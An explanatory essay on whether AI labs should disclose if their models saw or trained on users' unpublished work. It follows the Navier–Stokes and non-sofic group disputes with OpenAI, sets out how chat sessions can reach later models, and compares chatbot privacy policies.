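# Should AI labs disclose whether their models had access to other people's unpublished work?

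## Two disputes over mathematicians' unpublished work

AI companies now publish their own research, while many of their customers enter unfinished research into their products. This led to a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had spent most of a year working on a closely related problem with another mathematician, Levent Alpöge, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing code. Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had access to those drafts and whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. Only OpenAI has the records that could answer these questions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as a basic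 issue of trust, about whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished discoveries.

Any company that sells an AI product and also publishes research done with its own models is in OpenAI's position. The question is what such a company should disclose about third-party work, meaning drafts, proofs, code or ideas that belong to someone outside the company. Here, this mostly means unpublished work that people have typed into an AI product.

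### Models, agents and machine-checked proofs

An AI lab is an organisation that builds large AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the long computation that adjusts those numbers using data. Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint may reflect data that an earlier one was not trained on. An internal model is one that the lab uses itself but has not released. A prompt is the text given to a model to start a task. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code, look things up and carry on with a long task without a person approving each step.

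Stored drafts could reach a model in two ways. In run-time access, the model, its agents or the lab's staff read a person's stored data while working on a task. In training exposure, the lab trains the model on the data or on something made from it. No one then needs to open the drafts during the task, because whatever they contributed is already in the model's parameters. Many products have an opt-out, a setting or request that tells the lab not to train on a user's content.

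Both sides in the Navier–Stokes dispute relied on Lean, a computer language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a program can check every step. The editors' preface to *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), a set of expert comments from the Science Media Center Germany, warns that the AI may solve the wrong problem if someone translates the intended one into Lean incorrectly. A successful check establishes that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

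### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, called "blowup", in which speeds grow without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official wording has four versions. A proof that smooth flows stay smooth settles A or B, and a proof that a flow can break down settles C or D, which allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to even out a flow.

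Buckmaster and Alpöge studied the case with a force. They built on the approach of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups using rough forces, and tried to do the same with smooth ones. Buckmaster says they used Anthropic's Claude and, through Codex, OpenAI's models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6 Astra helped only with write-ups and with auditing arguments. Progress was slow for most of the year. On August 15, 2026, they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and by August 22 they had verified it in Lean. But Buckmaster says the model's proof was close to unreadable, and the two held it back to rewrite it so that other mathematicians could follow it. For a little over two weeks, the verified result existed only in private files and in the systems of the labs whose tools they had used.

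They were ordinary customers. Buckmaster paid for the tools out of research funds and had no formal agreement with OpenAI, unlike in an earlier collaboration with Google DeepMind.

OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On August 28, it began training a new internal model, which did unusually well on mathematics. On September 1, its staff heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. Encouraged by the rumours and the new model's scores, they set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, including versions A, B, C and D of Navier–Stokes.

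The staff also gave the agents easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into their prompts. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available during the effort, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. That puts the first launch on September 1 or early on September 2, so the published times are at least consistent with each other.

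Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The real cost of running the internal model is unknown, but the estimate gives some sense of how much a lab will now spend based on a rumour.

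Buckmaster had meanwhile heard a garbled version of the rumour that credited Anthropic, where Alpöge works. Alpöge had also received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. On September 3 Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there, explaining that the work was a personal collaboration with Alpöge and that they would post it shortly. The mathematician replied the same day, asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offering computing power. On Sunday, September 6, Buckmaster spoke twice by phone with that mathematician and with Sébastien Bubeck, a senior OpenAI researcher. Alpöge was not on the calls.

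Buckmaster learned on the calls that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. The word "forced" worried him because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the bare problem statement. He also says that OpenAI's description of the work changed during the conversation. He first heard that the model had simply been given the problem, and later that a whole team had been involved, that the model had started on easier problems including Euler, and that the prompt he saw had come from Codex. OpenAI's published account agrees with the later description on most of these points, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

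The two accounts differ on when OpenAI turned to forcing. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says it routinely handed out every version of the problem. The official wording of versions C and D mentions a force, so agents that received them were given the idea, and the shared route is weaker evidence than it may have seemed on the phone. Dated prompts would show who is right about the order of events. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts, and Buckmaster mentions seeing one.

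On the calls, Buckmaster also asked directly whether the model had had access to the Codex sessions or OpenAI had trained it on them. The answer, in the passage Willison quotes, was that the model "did not look up user data". He then asked again about training and, in his words, "did not get an answer".

OpenAI answered in writing two days later, on September 8, when it announced its proof. By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had released their own results, sooner than they wanted and in a state for which Buckmaster apologised. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it "cannot rule out", though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. De-identified data has had names and other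 identifying details removed, but it may still contain the users' ideas.

The denial is compatible with the caveat, which is about training rather than access. The denial covers both staff and agents, but only access for the purpose of solving this problem, and a lab may open or process user data for other purposes. In the caveat, OpenAI concedes the possibility that Buckmaster had asked about without getting a reply. The dates don't exclude it either, because OpenAI began training the model thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough and was still training it while the agents worked. OpenAI argues against any influence on the grounds that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is a different theorem, without a force.

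Buckmaster wrote that he was accusing no one and was setting out what he had heard and when. He said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know what the model had done, how it had done it, or whether OpenAI had used the pair's data. Some coverage still treated him as having accused OpenAI of theft, and Scientific American reported that the company denied all allegations.

The two sides also disagreed over authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result because, according to Willison's summary, OpenAI would not accept a competitor's employee as a co-author. OpenAI itself mentions only an offer to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority.

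The pair used Claude throughout, so Anthropic's systems also handled some of their unpublished work. Anthropic employs Alpöge, though Buckmaster says that neither his own employer nor Alpöge's had any official part in the project. If Anthropic published a result on fluid equations, an outsider could ask it the same questions about the Claude sessions that Buckmaster asked OpenAI about Codex, and would be no better able to check the answers.

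### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, had privately asked OpenAI much the same thing a month earlier. Thom studies groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as accurately as one likes. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether a non-sofic group existed. OpenAI's Astra model found one, and the company published the proof with nine other results.

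Thom's first reaction was friendly. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, he recalls waking on August 1 to emails about a result that had begun to circulate the day before. He was astonished, and in a way happy, to see that a decisive step (Proposition 2.3 of OpenAI's paper) used his joint work with Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, along with Kun's earlier work on expanders, which are networks that have few links but are hard to break apart. He had long hoped that this theory would find a serious application, and within a few days he had written an explanation of the proof's ideas for other mathematicians. OpenAI had acknowledged that the result drew heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which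 relays a report from the American outlet The Verge. So his complaint is not that OpenAI failed to cite his published theorems.

The dispute concerns the work that followed those theorems. In the months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been using ChatGPT to discuss extensions of Thom's work with Kun, including the expander matching problem. Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the email from Thom's later posts. Thom was curious whether the conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". As Thom reproduces it, Sellke's one-sentence reply was that, regarding the conversations with ChatGPT, "that did not happen."

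Thom did not contest the reply until OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes account with the caveat about de-identified data. He then described the exchange in three posts on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, in a thread with Buckmaster. By September 10 the German technology press had covered it, and heise online's *Streit um KI-Beweise* (2026) presented him as another mathematician with questions about private chats. Thom argues that OpenAI now separates access from training, as his email had from the start, but that the reply he received conflated them. In his view, the reply can only have been about direct access. He called it "unjustifiably broad and materially misleading", and in hindsight dishonest.

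The charge of dishonesty goes further than the evidence. Astra and the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof are different models, so OpenAI may have had grounds for a firm answer about Astra and two accounts in Dresden, and lacked such grounds a month later for a model still in training. It is also possible that nobody checked, and that Sellke was answering, in good faith, a question about whether the model had been reading Thom's chats. A flat denial about training requires somebody to trace the data from those accounts, and anything the lab made from it, through the training of the model. If OpenAI did this, it could have added a sentence to the email saying so.

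Thom had switched off training on his ChatGPT conversations on June 29, about a month before the result appeared. The setting is not retroactive, as Thom points out, so it does not settle what happened to earlier conversations or to any material OpenAI had already selected from them. Users cannot check whether a lab honours the setting, and Sellke's reply did not mention it. Thom's opt-out would also not by itself cover the Dresden colleague's account.

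Thom had another reason to be suspicious. Many specialists expected more from methods connected with quantum games than from the approach he had developed with Kun, yet the model showed detailed command of his approach. He did not treat this as proof, and any model could have learned the approach from his papers with Kun. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) notes that he stopped short of claiming that OpenAI had used his chats and asked it to disclose the basis for its denial. According to InternetUA, he wants to know which datasets were involved and on what terms OpenAI used them. He also rejects the idea that removing names solves the problem, because de-identification "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea" (quoted by The CyberSec Guru). That seems right for research in particular. When only a handful of people work on a question, the valuable part of a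 conversation is its ideas, which de-identification leaves in.

Notebookcheck reported that, as of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts. OpenAI also did not promptly comment to The Verge. Four weeks later, in their preface to Schmitt and colleagues, the editors wrote that mathematicians feared their inputs had been used in solving the Navier–Stokes problem and that the companies had denied it. As they described it, the denial was stronger than the one OpenAI published on September 8, because they left out the caveat about training.

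### Four separate questions

Buckmaster and Thom each asked about access and about training. Their cases raise four questions, and a lab could truthfully answer no to some and yes to others.

An employee who knew which problem the pair were working on might have opened their stored sessions. OpenAI has denied this for Navier–Stokes, and its denial explicitly covers its researchers. In Thom's case, staff access never directly came up, since he asked in his email about training data and the model's reasoning. The relevant evidence would be a data-access log, which records who or what program opened which stored data, when, and why.

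The same kind of log would show whether agents looked at the pair's work. OpenAI says that its agents did not see that work and that it monitored and isolated them throughout. The pair stored drafts in Codex, and OpenAI used Codex to merge the findings of its agent groups. OpenAI says this merging drew on the agents' own intermediate results. OpenAI's use of Codex does not imply that its agents read the pair's drafts there, just as sharing an email provider does not let two people read each other's mail.

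The two mathematicians got their least satisfactory answers on whether OpenAI trained the model on their work. One was met with silence and then a caveat, and the other received an unexplained denial. The question covers both the original conversations and derived data, which is material that a lab makes from user data, such as summaries, ratings, rewritten examples or test questions. An idea could pass into a model through any of these even if no sentence of the original survived. To answer the question, a lab would need a record of which data went into which model at which stage, and the record would have to trace derived material back to its source. Willison, who writes about these products for a living, complains that he cannot tell what labs mean when they say that they use his data to improve their models.

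Knowledge can also spread by rumour, and OpenAI says that a rumour set off its Navier–Stokes effort. The dispute is over how much the rumour contained. OpenAI says it wrongly believed, until the calls of September 6, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes itself, which suggests that it had heard little about their method. Buckmaster had heard that information about their progress was getting through. Even a bare report that someone has succeeded is very useful to a lab with thousands of agents to assign, and Willison compares it to computer security, where word that a flaw exists can be enough for others to find it. Acting on such a report is not necessarily wrong. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, one of the experts in Schmitt and colleagues, regards open mathematical questions as common property that nobody should reserve. But neither a data-access log nor a training record would include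 a conversation between two mathematicians, so a lab could open both to inspection without settling how much it had heard.

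## How a user's unpublished work can reach a later model

Suppose a mathematician types an unfinished lemma into a chatbot in spring, and in autumn the company's new model proves a theorem that depends on it. The model could have got the idea from the stored chat, from its training, or from a published paper or a rumour. These routes differ greatly in how much of an idea they can carry and what evidence they leave.

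### Reading stored sessions

A session can stay on the company's servers after the user closes the window. It contains the user's messages, the model's answers and any uploaded files, and in Codex it can include an entire project's files. An employee with the right permissions can open the session, and a program can put its text in an agent's prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the idea is available only for that task, but the agent can read all of it, including every definition and failed attempt.

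This route can transfer more of a user's work than any other, and it should be the easiest to check. The storage system can log every time a file is opened, and the agents' writing provides a second record. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages among its agents during the work on Navier–Stokes. If an agent had read the pair's drafts, later messages would probably contain signs of it, such as the pair's notation or a lemma with no work leading up to it. If OpenAI kept the messages, searching them might reveal an access missing from the log.

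People read users' chats for reasons unrelated to research. Citing leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the answers. Their dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of what the person has used the chatbot for, and in some cases where they live. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

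The instruction guides Cox describes deal with things like helpfulness, tone and flattery, and Cox reports no sign that reviewers look for research ideas. But human review complicates OpenAI's denial, which covers access by its researchers and agents for the purpose of solving the problem. The denial could still be true even if a contractor had graded one of the pair's chats for style.

### Training on conversations

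Before training on a session, a lab has to check whether it is allowed to use it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. The lab then filters the remaining data to reduce personal information, and usually removes duplicates and junk.

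Outsiders know very little about how labs then select sessions for training. A long session with an expert is attractive because the expert corrects the model's own mistakes, explains why an argument fails, and keeps going until something works. A lab can't get any of that by copying web pages. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it chooses among eligible sessions, so a mathematician can't tell whether a year of drafts was more likely than a routine request to end up in a training set.

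What happens to the selected text depends on the stage of training:

- In pre-training, the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If a session goes in here, the mathematician's own sentences are what the model learns to reproduce.
- In fine-tuning, the lab trains the model to imitate good answers. The user's message usually serves as context, and the model learns to produce the reply.
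- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The user's text only has to supply the task.

Reinforcement learning could be the most effective of these routes for mathematics, though it sounds the most harmless because the model copies nothing. If a Codex project contains an unpublished lemma stated in Lean, a lab could give a model the statement and reward any proof that Lean accepts. The model would practise until it could prove the lemma itself, without ever seeing the author's proof. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with anyone's project, but Codex has a separate setting for training on what OpenAI calls "full environments", so the company has at least provided for training on more than the text of a chat.

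OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model on data from user interactions, subject to users' settings, and names ChatGPT and Codex as sources. The summary covers Astra and its later releases, but not the internal model that proved the Navier–Stokes result.

### What removing names leaves behind

A user might write, "I'm a postdoc in Lyon. If you swap the order of the two limits in my draft, the bad term cancels." A good privacy filter removes the first sentence, because its purpose is to hide who the user is, and keeps the second, which is the part a competitor would want. A filter that also removed the ideas would leave nothing worth training on.

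Such filters also struggle with mathematics because surnames are part of its vocabulary. Deleting every surname makes "the Navier–Stokes equations" unintelligible, but keeping surnames leaves clues about which group of mathematicians a conversation came from. OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter model before contractors see them, and acknowledges that the model can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" or remove too much. Even a perfect filter would not hide much from a specialist because, as The CyberSec Guru points out, an idea can be unusual enough to identify its author to anyone in the field.

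Once the account number is gone, the lab's software finds nothing when it searches for everything that came from Thom, although a group theorist reading through the same data might recognise his work within minutes.

### Material made from sessions

A lab can also train on data derived from a conversation without training on the conversation itself. Cox's contractors produce some of this data when they read a prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several generated replies. Labs commonly use such ratings to train a grader, a second model that predicts how a person would rate an answer. The grader then scores the main model's answers to quite different questions. A mathematician's chat might slightly alter what the grader rewards, but a proof strategy seems unlikely to reach the main model through the grader.

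Synthetic examples, meaning training text written by a model, can pass on much more of a user's work. A lab could show a model one session, ask for fifty new problems of the same kind with worked solutions, and delete the session. OpenAI trained Astra partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also used specialised models, some from other companies, to write examples in areas where training data is scarce, as it is in research-level mathematics. It is unclear from the summary whether any of these examples were based on a user's session.

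A user's unpublished work can influence a later model without being used to train it. A lab might turn a user's hard question into a test item, then keep whichever checkpoint does best on the test. The question would then have influenced which checkpoint the lab kept, even though a complete list of training data would not include it.

Data derived from users' chats is the hardest to trace. A synthetic problem may be labeled with a date and the name of the model that wrote it, but the lab can trace it to a user only if it recorded that link from the start. Without the link, opting out or deleting a chat later doesn't affect the data the lab has already made from it.

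### Papers, the web and rumours

Much of what looks like a leak could have come from public sources. OpenAI's crawler collected web pages for Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026, and the company lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant sources. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the Navier–Stokes agents had access to a stored copy of the internet.

A more recent proof suggests how much of a proof can come from published work. In November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Dehaye (2026), in *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, describes a preprint that looked for precedents for 58 steps of the Lean proof. Every step used a technique already in the literature, and for 48 of them somebody had already made the same inference in full. One ingredient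 came from a manuscript that OpenAI had published.

A precedent for a step is easier to find once someone has taken it, so the count doesn't prove that Claude learned each technique from the source in question. But it does suggest that outsiders should be careful about inferring a leak from a resemblance. If nearly every step of a great proof has a precedent, a private draft is valuable because it shows which steps to combine, in what order, and which combinations its author has tried and abandoned. None of that is in the published papers, and someone comparing two finished proofs may not be able to see it.

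Rumours carry less detail but arrive faster. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". As Altman describes it, the rumour included two useful facts, that the problem was within reach and that a language model could solve it, but it need not have included the answer. OpenAI says it set agents to work on both possible answers, which, if true, is consistent with a rumour that didn't include which one was correct. Any record of the rumour is in emails, staff chats and people's memories.

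### How much a model keeps from a text

Labs worry about a model repeating its training data to strangers. When Willison asked someone at OpenAI whether a secret key typed into Codex might appear in another person's session, they told him that the company calls this "regurgitation" and takes great pains to prevent it. Thom and Buckmaster worry instead that a model might have learned something from their drafts even if it could never recite a line of them.

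A model is unlikely to retain much of any single text, because it trains on so many. A 30-page draft is perhaps 20,000 tokens, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion, so one reading of the draft would be less than two billionths of the total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they used ordinary text instead, and more of it than a model could store, the models memorised less about each text and relied more on general patterns. But texts with rare words tended to be memorised more than others, and unpublished research is full of unusual terms and combinations.

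Text that appears only a few times in training can still have some effect on a model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted short, odd passages into the further training of several models. After three exposures, a surprising word from a passage became more likely in unrelated contexts, and the effect was stronger the less likely the word had been beforehand. But the training runs were far smaller than a leading lab's, and the effect was a change in word choice. It was mostly a nuisance because the models misapplied what they had learned, which is very different from using an idea well.

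Models have difficulty using an idea they have seen only in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts and tested them on simple reversals and deductions from those facts. The models generally did better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had learned them through fine-tuning. Adding written-out inferences to the training data improved performance after fine-tuning. If this carries over to mathematics, an agent that reads a draft while working would get far more from it than a model trained on the draft. A lab that expands a draft into worked examples for training would also get more from it than one that trains on the raw transcript.

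Other work shows that a model can use information it could not recite because its training text never states it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it, though none of the fine-tuning text named it. The model needed many examples, and the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

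Testing only for exact copies can also understate how much training data a model has retained. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got models to reproduce examples used in their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then compared the output with the originals by wording and by meaning. They conservatively estimated that comparing wording alone would have missed about nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

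Together, these results suggest that one pass over one raw transcript is unlikely to teach a model a proof strategy it could use months later. This becomes considerably more likely if the lab selects the session as valuable, rewrites it in many forms and has the model practise on the results. These are judgements about plausibility, since none of the experiments involved a model the size of those in dispute or an idea at the frontier of research.

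### Why a lab may not know

Suppose OpenAI tried to give Buckmaster a complete answer about training. A search by account would miss any data without account numbers. Staff could also search the training sets for passages that match the pair's sessions. OpenAI would need the pair's permission for this, because someone would have to open the sessions, which OpenAI says has not happened. This search would find copies and near-copies, but it would probably miss a synthetic problem that uses the same trick in different notation.

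Finding a match would not show whether it made a difference. During training, each adjustment to the parameters averages over a large batch of examples from many sources, and the next adjustment starts from the result, so no part of the finished model comes from one session alone. To measure what the session contributed, the lab would have to train the model again without it and compare the two, and nobody will do that with a frontier model to settle a question of credit. Other methods can estimate the effect with less computation, but they are hard to check at this scale.

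"Cannot rule out" may accurately describe what OpenAI knows, but that uncertainty is partly a result of how the company keeps its records. A lab that tracked the origin of its data from the beginning could say more.

A lab can rule out a session's influence on a model's training without searching anything if it knows that the session took place after the training's cutoff date for user data. That cutoff must apply to derived data as well as to data used directly.

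### The dates in the Navier–Stokes case

OpenAI may have used this kind of reasoning on September 9, the day after it published its caveat. In a new statement to the New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including training.

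| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 9 | The two months in OpenAI's later denial begin |
| August 6 | Latest collection date that OpenAI gives for Astra's training data |
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for Euler with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training the internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumour and begins its effort |
| September 1–5 | OpenAI switches its agents to a further-trained version of the model |
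| September 5 | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes the proof and the caveat about de-identified data |
| September 9 | OpenAI issues the stronger denial |

The dates don't rule out run-time access. The drafts were in Codex the whole time the agents were working, and the only evidence against this route is OpenAI's statement that nobody looked. The dates do narrow the search of a data-access log to about five days for the agents. For staff, the relevant period runs from August 15, or from whenever the first tip reached OpenAI, until September 5.

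The dates alone don't settle whether the model was trained on the conversations. Even the drafts from the day of the breakthrough could have reached the model in the three weeks before it finished the proof, which would be quick but not implausible. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with some data from as late as August 6, four weeks earlier, although it doesn't say whether the latest data came from users. If the September 9 statement is true, it rules out training on the most important sessions, including the Euler breakthrough and the Lean verification.

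OpenAI's denial leaves out the sessions from before July. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mathstodon, asked about those sessions and about how OpenAI could be categorical now when it couldn't rule anything out earlier. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one covers the whole year and the later one covers only the end of it. A cut-off for user data in early July would explain both, as would a change in Buckmaster's settings around then. An account that had been ineligible for training all along fits less well, because OpenAI could then have issued the denial for the entire year.

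Buckmaster says that in the earlier months the pair worked through the literature, improved various preliminary results, and obtained blowup with a smooth force for a related equation, which describes flow through porous material. He gives no date for that last result, but if it came before July 9, the sessions that OpenAI's denial does not cover contain a working example of the approach. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's Codex prompts, so it wouldn't cover sessions from any account of Alpöge's.

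Derived data is subject to the same timing, plus the time needed to make it. The phrase "in any way" presumably covers derived data for the last two months. Whether data derived from earlier sessions could have reached a later model remains an open question, with one small exception. The pair worked chiefly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and their conversations can't have helped train the version they were using. Synthetic data written by that version therefore can't pass on anything from those conversations unless somebody put them in its prompt.

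The published papers were available throughout. The stored copy of the internet could have included the pair's own papers only if OpenAI made or updated it after they released them, but it might have included gossip about them. OpenAI hasn't said when it made the copy. It accepts that a rumour started the effort, and the dates agree with its account on this point.

Most of the uncertainty about training is about the date of the latest user session that contributed to any version of the internal model used on the problem. OpenAI could publish that date without revealing anything about any user. The next most useful information would be the pair's account types and settings, including the Codex setting for full environments, and the pair could provide it themselves.

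### Thom's opt-out

Thom switched off training on June 29. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its ten results of August 1, including the non-sofic group, came from "an internal version of Astra". If OpenAI honoured the setting, it kept Thom's new conversations out of training for the 33 days before the results, apart from any he chose to rate. Data takes time to get from a chat into a finished model, so those conversations were probably the least likely to have affected the results. It is still unclear whether OpenAI trained on Thom's chats from earlier months or on the Dresden colleague's.

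The cut-off date is also missing for the version of Astra that found the group. We can't get it from the public summary, because the latest date there, August 6, falls after the result came out. The Astra that OpenAI released therefore contains data that the earlier version cannot have had. If the earlier version's user data stopped before Thom and his colleague began discussing expander matching, then Sellke's "that did not happen" was correct about training as well as access, and he could have shown this by adding the date.

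## What privacy policies promise and what users can check

A mathematician deciding whether to put a draft into a chatbot has little information beyond the company's privacy policy and help pages. Companies write these mainly with privacy law in mind. That law protects personal data such as names and addresses, so a policy can be clear about those and still leave unclear what happens to an unpublished idea. Users also can't verify most of the policy's claims.

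### Six developers' policies in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies for the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They gathered 28 documents, most of them as they stood in May 2025, and sorted the provisions by hand under headings drawn mainly from California's privacy law. One researcher coded each document and another checked the result.

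The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on customers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot. The companies typically left business customers' data out of training, while ordinary users had to ask for that protection, if they could get it. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta, though the paper's summary table lists one for Google.

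The team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company's secondary pages described practices that its main policy left out. The team also seems to have lost track in places. The paper's text lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files, but its table of data sources says "Not Specified" for the same entry, which is the one a mathematician with a draft to upload would need. OpenAI had cleared this up by late October 2026, when its help page on consumer data listed files among the content it may use, depending on the user's settings. Microsoft, by contrast, excluded the contents of uploaded files from training in 2025, so with its chatbot it could matter whether someone attached a draft or pasted it in.

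The study covers companies' written policies, so it can't show whether the companies followed them. It also describes the policies at one point in time, and one of the six companies, Anthropic, changed its terms before the paper came out. Wheeler (2025) recorded for the Open Terms Archive, in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, that Anthropic had trained on chats only if users opted in, and then switched to training on them unless users opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025, to choose. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on their problem for most of a year before August 2026, so if they used personal Claude accounts, most or all of their sessions fell under the newer terms.

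### Opting out

People with individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts can opt out of training in ChatGPT's data controls or through OpenAI's privacy portal. The opt-out covers only new conversations, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a new message in an old conversation counts. Opting out elsewhere doesn't change the separate Codex setting for full environments, and OpenAI doesn't state on its page whether that setting starts on or off. The default exclusion for business accounts also covers the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and lasts until the customer opts in.

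OpenAI revised this wording while Buckmaster and Alpöge were working. A version dated March 13, 2026 listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of services for individuals. By June 3 the examples were ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI had added a warning that a conversation the user rates may be used for training even if the user has opted out. The March list didn't exempt Codex, because it only gave examples, but someone putting drafts into Codex that spring could have read the page without realising that it applied to them.

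Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who turns the setting off also withdraws previous chats from future training, though not from training runs in progress or from finished models. Under that rule, an opt-out like Thom's would also have kept his earlier conversations out of any later run. With the setting on, however, adding one question to an old thread could make the whole thread eligible for training, because the 2025 terms apply to "new or resumed" chats and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use the entire related conversation.

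Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity, which also controls whether chats appear in the user's history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying privacy hub, turning the setting off keeps future chats out of training. The user can delete earlier chats, but any that human reviewers have already read stay with Google for up to three years. Turning the setting off also prevents Gemini from using its remote computer to run code and disconnects it from the user's Google Workspace files. A mathematician who wants Gemini to work as an agent on a project from a personal account therefore has to leave training on.

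| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms, unless noted | June 3 and October 28, 2026 | July and August 2026 | October 13 and 26, 2026 | May 2025, from King and colleagues |
| Trains on personal accounts by default | Yes | Yes, though new users see the choice at sign-up (2025) | Yes, while Keep activity is on | Yes |
| How to opt out | ChatGPT data controls or privacy portal; separate Codex setting for full environments | Privacy settings | Turn off Keep activity | Opt-out available |
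| Opt-out covers earlier chats | No | Yes, for future training runs | No, but the user can delete them | Not reported |
| Exceptions to the opt-out | Conversations the user rates | Chats the user rates; chats flagged for safety review | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data | Not reported |
| Retention | Deleted chats go within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 5 years if training is on; deleted chats go within 30 days; up to 2 years for flagged chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep activity off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Not indefinite |
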